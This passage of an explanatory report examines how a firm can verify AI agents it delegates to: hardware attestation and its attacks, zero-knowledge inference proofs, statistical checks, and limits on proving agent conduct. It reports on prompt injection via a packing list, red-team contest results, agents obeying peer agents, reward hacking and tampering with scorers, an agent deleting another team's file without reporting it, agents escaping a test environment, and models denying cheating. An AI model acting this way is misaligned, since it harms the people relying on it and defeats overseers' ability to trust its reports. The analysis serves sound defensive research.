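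Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside the threat model for their products. That fairly describes what they had promised, but companies sell confidential computing as protection from whoever runs the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues make this objection in *DDRop*, which they disclosed in September 2026 after informing both manufacturers. Their device costs \$159 in parts, and an attacker can install it in one brief visit. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The memory encryption doesn't detect this because it keeps data secret without recording whether the data is fresh. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed remote attestation.

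Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets a cloud company's own management software read and modify virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that recovers data from such machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned the second an official vulnerability number. Manufacturers can sometimes fix flaws like these with an update, but missing freshness is a property of the memory encryption itself.

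How much the physical attacks matter depends on who owns B's servers. Confidential computing usually protects a customer from a cloud company's staff, who have little reason to attack that customer in particular. Here, A doubts B's provider. If the provider owns the servers, it has unlimited physical access and a financial reason to use it, since it could charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. If it rents them from a large cloud company, it would need an accomplice there. A would prefer that the provider rent, but a quote doesn't show where the machine is.

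### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the hardware from the trusted base. The provider first publishes a commitment $C_W$, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights $W$ without revealing them. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it then proves that

$$\exists W:\quad \mathrm{Commit}(W) = C_W \ \text{ and } \ y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $F$ is the model's calculation and $r$ is the random seed for choosing words. The prover turns the calculation into equations, and the verifier tests them at random points where a false claim would almost certainly fail. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the reason for going to this trouble: a router could substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could alter the words in transit, and judging from the output alone is unreliable.

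These proofs now take much less computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits zkLLM, a 2024 system, with the first proof for a model of 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November there were two systems for models that companies might offer. Anthropic and its collaborators released one, a prototype called FlashProve, which is described in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented the other. The zkLLM figures below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which ran it on a smaller model.

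| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |

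FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single graphics processor. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. FlashProve had an overhead of about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load. The two projects used different baselines, so these figures don't show which is more efficient. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which compares other published systems, found slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times.

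Running a model once costs very little, so a proof can be affordable even with an overhead of 50 times. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. The firm could easily afford several on a shipment with a budget of 2,000 euros.

### What an inference proof covers

The FlashProve figure of 110 tokens a second is slightly misleading, because most of those tokens are text that the model reads. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that each FlashProve proof by default checks one token of output, the model's most likely continuation. It doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated answer verifies as a shorter answer. B's provider could therefore drop the last item from a declaration without invalidating the proof. Sable covers every generated token, as well as the random choices and where the model stopped. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) attempts to extend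 FlashProve's approach to ordinary commercial services, including their use of random sampling.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. They reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights. FlashProve hides the weights. Its one-time commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

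B alternates between running a model and calling tools, such as a search of the tariff database, so a proof of one model call doesn't cover the other steps. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *zkAgent* that a dishonest provider could fabricate a tool's results as well as substitute the model. Their design proves the agent's whole transcript at once. If the tariff database belongs to someone else, A would still need evidence, such as the database's signature, that the rate in the transcript is the one the database returned.

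### Why A can't just run the model again

If the model is public, A could try the simpler check of running it on the same prompt and comparing the answers. This often fails even when B is honest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token.

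The cause is rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so the order of addition can change a sum. With ordinary 16-digit precision,

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

In the second sum, the 1 is lost because it is too small to register next to $10^{20}$. A model adds up billions of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then generated from different text.

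FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The provider has to serve that version because the proof doesn't cover the original. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. The difference may be acceptable, but if the customs association tested the original, its results don't strictly apply to the version that A can verify.

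### Statistical checks

Methods that need less computation allow some variation and test whether it is larger than rounding would explain. Jack Min Ong and colleagues (2025) designed TOPLOC, in which the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the answer. A checker who has the weights runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

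In experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. As with B's 300 clean declarations, this limits how high the error rate could be but doesn't show that it is zero. A provider could also evade the method by having a cheap model write the answer and the advertised model merely read it, which would produce a genuine fingerprint. To catch this, the checker would have to test separately whether the advertised model would plausibly have generated those words.

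*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a method between a fingerprint and a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. The client checks them in 12.4 milliseconds without having the model. One path covers only a small part of the calculation, so the client gets weaker assurance than from a full proof. The provider also has to disclose the weights along that path.

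When A has access only to B's answers, it can compare many of them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) call this model equality testing. Their statistical test, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's service for one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights.

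The providers of those endpoints weren't necessarily cheating, since compressing the model or adding a safety instruction can also make a service's answers differ. Suppose A tests 100 providers, ten of which have substituted a cheaper model. With the error rates above, A would flag about eight of the ten, but also four or five of the 90 honest ones, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. The test also covers a service's answers in general, so a provider that used the cheaper model for one customer in twenty would be hard to catch, and no result would show which model prepared the firm's declaration.

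If B's model is secret, A has no trusted copy to compare it with. The association could save B's answers from its test and let clients compare later answers with them. This would reveal some changes to B, but not what B was running originally.

### Answers that are cheaper to check than to produce

For some tasks, A can check the answer directly without knowing what ran. Suppose B has to fit 300 boxes into a container. Finding an arrangement may take a long search, but A can quickly confirm that no boxes overlap and none stick out. This check works whether B used the advertised model, a cheaper one or a person. A claim that no smaller container would do is harder to check, because a valid arrangement doesn't rule out a tighter one.

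The multiplication of large matrices, or tables of numbers, has a particularly neat check, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose B claims that $XY = Z$, where all three matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The usual way of computing the product takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Instead of repeating it, A picks a random column $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones and checks whether

$$X(Yr) = Zr$$

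This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, because A only ever multiplies a matrix by a single column. A correct product always passes. To see how a wrong one can fail, take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $Z$ should be 50. There are four possible choices of $r$:

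| $r$ | $X(Yr)$ | $Zr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

A therefore catches this mistake half the time. The same holds, at least, for any mistake in a matrix of any size. Let $D = XY - Z$. If $Z$ is wrong, $D$ has some entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. For $Z$ to pass, row $i$ of $Dr$ has to be zero:

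$$d_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{l \ne j} d_{il}\,r_l = 0$$

Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, at most one value of $r_j$ satisfies this equation. Since $r_j$ is equally likely to be zero or one, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If A repeats the test with $k$ independent choices of $r$, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most $1/2^k$.

After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. The guarantee doesn't depend on B's honesty, software or hardware, but A must choose $r$ after receiving $Z$. If B knew that A would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. The numbers also have to be exact, or rounding would make correct products fail.

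### Proofs and software tests

Machine-checked proofs have the same asymmetry. B might work for days on a proof that a payment program never exceeds its total budget, and A could then check it with a proof checker, without relying on B. However, A has to be sure that the theorem states what A wanted to know.

FlashProve shows how much work this can leave. Its developers proved in the proof language Lean that the protocol is sound, and they wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier gave the same results on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out.

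Software tests are easier to write but cover less. Suppose A hires B to write a duty calculator and has 50 past shipments with known duties. A can run the program on all 50 in seconds. But if B has seen the answers, it could write a program that just looks them up. A can prevent this by choosing the shipments at random after B delivers the program. Even then, 50 correct answers show with 95% confidence only that the program fails on less than about 6% of similar shipments.

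### Checking a customs form

The firm's actual task is harder to check than any of these. Suppose B declares goods worth 3,500 euros, assigns them a tariff code with a 4% duty, and arrives at 140 euros. A can check parts of this cheaply:

| Part of the declaration | What A can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of duty | 4% of 3,500 is 140 | The value or the rate |
| Tariff code | The code exists and carries a 4% duty | The code may describe different goods |
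| Weight and value | They match the exporter's documents | The documents may be false |
| Country of origin | The certificate has a valid signature | The issuer may have been misled |
| Acceptance | The customs office has recorded the declaration | A later audit may reject it |

If the right code carries a 6% duty, the firm owes 210 euros, and every check in the middle column still succeeds. No program can complete the table, because some of the answers depend on what is physically in the boxes and on how officials interpret the tariff. A firm can settle the interpretation by asking a customs authority for an advance ruling on a code. But the ruling applies only to goods that match the description in the request, so someone still has to open a box and check that they do.

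A second customs agent's opinion would catch some mistakes, but that agent can't see the goods either.

### Delegating only what someone can verify

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available method. The parties agree on the method before work begins.

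The proposal allows four ways to check a result. The client can inspect it directly or pay a trusted third party to audit it. The remote agent can supply a cryptographic proof. Or several agents can judge the result, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. Agents that make the same mistake would still be rewarded for agreeing, so this last method works best when the judges are built differently. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a dishonest agent may put a prompt injection in its work to manipulate an AI system that checks it.

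Verification along a chain follows the contracts. C proves to B that it paid the duty, B checks this and passes C's signed statement to A, and A checks both B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. If C's mistake costs the firm money, A holds B liable and B has to recover the loss from C. This division of work is sensible because B knows more about C than A does. But C's signature shows only what C stated. If B and C collude in a fraud, A still receives a complete set of valid signatures, so the proposal would have a trusted third party certify B's monitoring.

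Applied to the shipment, contract-first decomposition separates the arithmetic, the payment and the comparison of documents, all of which A can verify, from the choice of tariff code, which it can't. This shows the firm where to spend money on a licensed broker. But splitting the choice of code any further won't help, because an agent or a person still has to decide whether a device is mainly a battery or mainly a lamp. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks can cause disagreement even with precise criteria. They propose a period in which the client can dispute the result, with a deposit at stake and a panel of human experts or AI agents to decide. If an error comes to light after that period, the agent's reputation suffers but the money may be gone.

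Much of what the firm wants from B is judgement that nobody can easily check. An agent that followed the rule strictly would never delegate such work, and would often have to do it itself with less expertise.

### A valid proof of a bad payment

A proof of execution does not rule out hallucination. If B's model invents a tariff code, that code is still $F(W, x, r)$, so the proof verifies. Hu and Rong write that proof strongly addresses hallucination, but this is true only of a proof that the result is correct.

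Manipulation can also pass these checks. Suppose the packing list contains the hidden instruction to pay a "port release fee", and B obeys it. The hardware's quote is genuine because B is running the approved program. The inference proof is also valid, because the packing list is part of the prompt $x$ and the approved model orders the payment when given that prompt. Better cryptography would make it more certain that B's own model ordered the payment, but it wouldn't detect the manipulation.

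Suppose an employee of B's provider notices the fee and deletes it before the order goes out. The firm would have wanted the corrected order, but that order would fail verification because the model didn't produce it.

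## Conduct: whether an agent's behaviour can be proved in advance

An inference proof can show that B's own model ordered the fake "port release fee". The firm would much rather have had a proof, before it hired B, that the model would never order such a payment. That would be a proof of conduct, the last of the six claims inside "A trusts B". Nobody can currently give one for an agent like B, and the argument for this has four premises:

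1. The behaviour the firm intends has no complete formal specification.
2. B acts on open-ended text, and some of that text comes from people who want B to misbehave.
3. Existing proof methods for neural networks cover narrow properties, mostly of small networks.
4. The firm can't inspect another provider's model.

A formal proof has the form $H \vdash \forall E \in \mathcal{E}: (M \parallel E) \models \varphi$, and each premise concerns a different part of it. Without a specification, there is no $\varphi$ to prove. Open-ended text makes the adversary class $\mathcal{E}$ very large. Weak proof methods can't supply the derivation, and a client that can't inspect B doesn't have $M$. The premises aren't equally strong, and the client's inability to inspect B matters less than it seems to.

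### Writing down what B should do

Some conduct is easy to specify, such as "B never orders a payment above 600 euros", which is a condition on one number. Protecting the customer list is much harder to specify. A rule could forbid B to send the list to anyone outside the firm, but B could obey it and still tell a competitor that the firm's biggest buyer is in Graz and reorders every March. A stricter rule could forbid any message that depends on the list, but that would also forbid the customs declaration, which needs the buyer's address. Somebody would have to write down which uses of each fact are proper, and firms normally leave that to an employee's judgement.

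One can rightly object that a complete specification is too much to ask. Nobody has one for a human customs broker, and engineers who verify aircraft software prove a list of important properties rather than "the aircraft behaves well". This limits what the premise supports. The firm can't have a proof that B will behave as intended in general, but it could still have a proof that B will never do a particular bad thing, if the other premises allowed it.

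### Rice's theorem

Some people reach the pessimistic conclusion faster by citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

To prove this, suppose an algorithm $D$ could decide whether any given program has the property "never orders a payment above 600 euros". Let `bad` be any program that lacks the property. To find out whether some other program $Q$ ever stops, we can build a new program that first runs $Q$ and then does whatever `bad` does. If $Q$ stops, the new program orders an excessive payment. If $Q$ runs forever, the new program never orders anything, so it has the property. $D$ could therefore determine whether any program $Q$ stops, but Alan Turing proved in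 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, so B's behaviour might still be provable. For example, a program with no payment instruction plainly never orders a payment. Harrison and colleagues' result about access rights likewise left room for proofs about particular systems.

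B's network is also finite. Its weights are fixed, its prompts have a maximum length, and its numbers have limited precision, so there are finitely many possible inputs and each calculation stops. Someone could test every input in principle, but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number doesn't rule out a proof, since proofs often cover far more cases than anyone could test one by one.

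The agent as a whole is slightly more complicated than the network, because it runs the network in a loop, saves notes and reads them back. With unlimited storage, such agents could imitate any program, and Rice's theorem would apply to them as a class. But real agents have finite disks, and a provider can cap the number of steps. Even without a cap, a proof about B in particular could exist.

### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

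The real obstacle is how hard such proofs are to find. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The output $y$ is the distance between the inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A fast verifier might bound each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so this proves only that $y \le 2$. The bound is too loose because the two units are never positive together. To prove $y \le 1$, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1 \le 1$. Otherwise, $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2 \le 1$. Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with $n$ of them may need $2^n$ cases.

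Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a method that avoids most of these cases in practice, although they proved that the general problem is NP-complete. They applied it to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that warns drones of collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property they checked is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of position and speed.

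That is a real proof of conduct, and it works because five physical quantities describe the whole situation. For most larger networks, researchers prove something more modest called local robustness. If $x$ is a photograph that the network classifies correctly, they prove that

$$\forall x':\ \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

which means that changing any pixels by at most $\varepsilon$ leaves the answer the same. By 2023 the annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But each proof covers the surroundings of one photograph, and the next photograph needs another proof.

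Local robustness is also a poor fit for packing lists, because the size of a change to the text doesn't determine whether the answer should change. Adding the word "not" is a small change that should often alter the answer, whereas adding a hidden instruction to pay somebody is a large change that should not affect whom B pays.

Researchers have proved broader statements about transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but only for toy versions. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked, and the bounds got looser where the network's weights contained small errors with no pattern that a proof could use. This is discouraging for proofs about large models,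 which presumably contain many such errors.

FlashProve handles a model of 400 billion parameters, but it proves only what the model computed from one prompt, while a proof of conduct has to cover every prompt. The image classifier has about 3,000 times fewer parameters than that model. Better tools may close this gap, and AI systems that write proofs will probably help, but someone will still have to state what B is supposed to do.

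### Text from people who want B to fail

A proof that covers only ordinary packing lists would be of little use if an attacker can write an unusual one. Contests in which people try to make agents break their rules strongly support the premise about hostile text. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes one in which attackers succeeded against all 50 agents and caused 60,000 policy violations, about one in every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports a later contest, published in March 2026, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and "no model came out clean". Gray Swan is a security company that runs these contests and sells protection, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

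Models have become harder to break. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

B's provider can reduce the amount of hostile text that reaches the model. Ordinary software could copy weights and quantities into fixed fields and discard the rest of the packing list, except for the descriptions of the goods. Those would still have to reach the model, because the tariff code depends on them.

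### Requests from other agents

In a delegation chain, much of the text an agent reads comes from other agents, and models may treat it differently from a user's text. Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025). They gave language models access to a computer and tried to get them to run harmful commands by three routes. They counted how many models each route worked on, and the paper's first version and a later one give quite different results:

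| Where the request came from | First version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 7 (41%) | 17 (94%) |
| A document the model retrieved | 9 (53%) | 15 (83%) |
| Another agent | 14 (82%) | 18 (100%) |

In both versions, some models that resisted the other routes ran the same command when a peer agent asked. But the gap between peer and user requests shrank from seven models to one, because almost every model in the later version also obeyed the user. The figures count how many models failed, not how often each one complied, so they don't show how much more persuasive a peer is. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The safest conclusion is that a request from another agent was at least as likely to succeed as the same request from a user. That is already a problem for C, which gets all its instructions from B.

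Agents can also influence each other without asking for anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automatic check instead of solving the problem.

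When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

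Vaid didn't compare peers with users, so the experiments don't settle the question Lupinacci and colleagues raised. But they do create a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time. If the customs association tests B alone and finds that it rarely cheats, B may still cheat more often when it works alongside agents that cheat.

### Cheating without an attacker

B may also misbehave when nobody is trying to make it do so. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had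 to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
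| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the firm needs to know exactly which model B uses, not just which company developed it. Hardware attestation or an inference proof can sometimes establish this. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the ranking more credible.

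Even the best score falls well short of a guarantee. If 0.8% carried over to the firm's shipments and each job were independent, B would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs. The 0.8% is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score, but a firm whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating in far more than 0.8% of its jobs.

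Some evidence suggests that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, cites research published by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. It also describes how, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it.

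Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three different prompts. With no warning, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still achieved some of their successes by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this may be chance, because each combination of model, task and prompt was run only once, for a total of 1,518 recorded runs.

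Asking B afterwards what it did can't replace watching it, because B may not admit to cheating. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on security tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### What an inspector can establish

If B's conduct can't be proved from outside, inspecting its model might help, but the argument's last premise is that under opaque execution the firm has no right to do so. A provider could still choose to run an open model whose weights anyone can download. Or, if a proof of good conduct existed, the provider could publish a commitment to its secret weights and show in zero knowledge that the proof applies to them. Secrecy would then be only an inconvenience, but no such proof exists, so the firm has to rely on the judgement of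 whoever can inspect the model.

The best example of what such people can conclude is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low, and states its findings as likelihoods throughout. For instance, it calls severe hidden misalignment that would show in all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". Four weaker findings support that judgement, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak findings can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic lists a possible flaw of this kind among the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

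In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

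The reviewers had limited privileged access. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The result therefore shows that an expert with the company's full written case couldn't rule out misalignment, but not that an expert with months inside the company would also fail. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), deeper access allowed an earlier project to state a limit on risk without the caveats that previous ones had needed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), written when the models were weaker, agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage was low.

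However, giving evaluators deeper access doesn't automatically help outsiders. The evaluators saw a great deal for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) doubts that "verification" is the right word yet, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants evaluators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

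A small firm that hires B is in a much weaker position than any of these reviewers, because it sees only B's card and messages. B's provider may have rented its model from a large developer and never seen the weights either. In that case, the provider can promise to pay for damage, but it can't honestly promise how the model will behave. Jurkovic and colleagues also found that examples missing from the public version of the report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested, so a client that relied on the public version would have been too optimistic.

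The firm only wants to know whether B will leak a customer list, whereas METR asks whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Tests can measure ordinary carelessness fairly well, but they are much worse at detecting a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity to misbehave comes up.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think the field should stop trying to establish that a model is well behaved and prove something about its effects instead. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

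- a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model

The AI itself can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands. It might propose a route for the shipment together with a proof that the cost can't exceed 2,000 euros, and a small checker would accept or reject the proposal. This replaces the hard problem of verifying billions of parameters with the problems of writing a good world model and a good specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these are hard too, and describe a range of levels for each part, from no guarantee to full proof. When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already directing a British government-funded research programme on the idea, with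 a budget of £59 million.

Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the probability that an action causes harm rather than proving it safe. The system estimates that probability under the most pessimistic theory that still fits the evidence reasonably well, and allows the action if the estimate is low. The bound holds only if a correct theory is among those considered, and somebody still has to define harm.

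Andrew Dickson makes the main case against the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that links the two. Dickson argues that nobody has a detailed enough model of the most worrying threats, or measurements precise enough to use with one. The same limit applies in ordinary cases. No equation predicts how a customs official will interpret the tariff, so no certificate can guarantee that the customs office will accept B's code.

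The programme's supporters have a good answer where the "world" is itself software, because the rules of a programming language are a nearly perfect world model. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs met the specifications. The success rates were encouraging, at 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and today's models would presumably do better. The critics' objection holds for customs officials and competitors, at least for now, but the supporters are right about the payment software that handles the firm's money.

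### Treating B as the adversary

This suggests a practical reply to the whole argument, which is to prove properties of the system around the agent. In the formula, B moves from $M$, the system under study, to $\mathcal{E}$, the list of possible attackers. The new $M$ is the bank's payment program, and the theorem becomes

$$H \vdash \forall B:\ (\mathrm{Bank} \parallel B) \models \sum_i p_i \le 2000$$

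where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the payments on the firm's token and $B$ ranges over every possible behaviour of the agent, including the worst. It no longer matters that B reads hostile text, that its network is too large to verify, or that its weights are secret, since the proof assumes nothing good about B. The specification is one line of arithmetic. Among the assumptions in $H$ are that the bank keeps a running total, that its real code matches the model of it, and that nobody steals the firm's key.

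The theorem replaces the claim "B will behave as intended" with a claim about the bank, "whatever B does, payments on the firm's token will total at most 2,000 euros". It gives the firm no new reason to think B is honest, and B could still waste the entire 2,000 euros. B could also pass the customer list to a competitor, because that message never goes through the bank.

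## Enforcement between providers and where it stops

The bank can cap spending on the firm's token because every payment on that token goes through the bank. Protecting the customer list the same way would require an enforcement point on every route the list could leave by. A's provider can guard the routes out of its own systems, but B's provider controls the routes out of B's systems.

### Reference monitors

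Security researchers call an ideal enforcement point a reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, traces the idea to Anderson's 1972 work and gives three requirements. The monitor must get control whenever an event the policy covers occurs, it must block anything that would violate the policy, and attackers must not be able to tamper with it.

This arrangement suits agents fairly well, because a language model only produces text. When A's model outputs an instruction to send B a document, ordinary software reads it and makes the network request. A's provider can route every such request through a gateway that checks it against a policy, and configure the network so that A can't send requests any other way. Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call as it is made, instead of giving the agent broad permission at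 the start.

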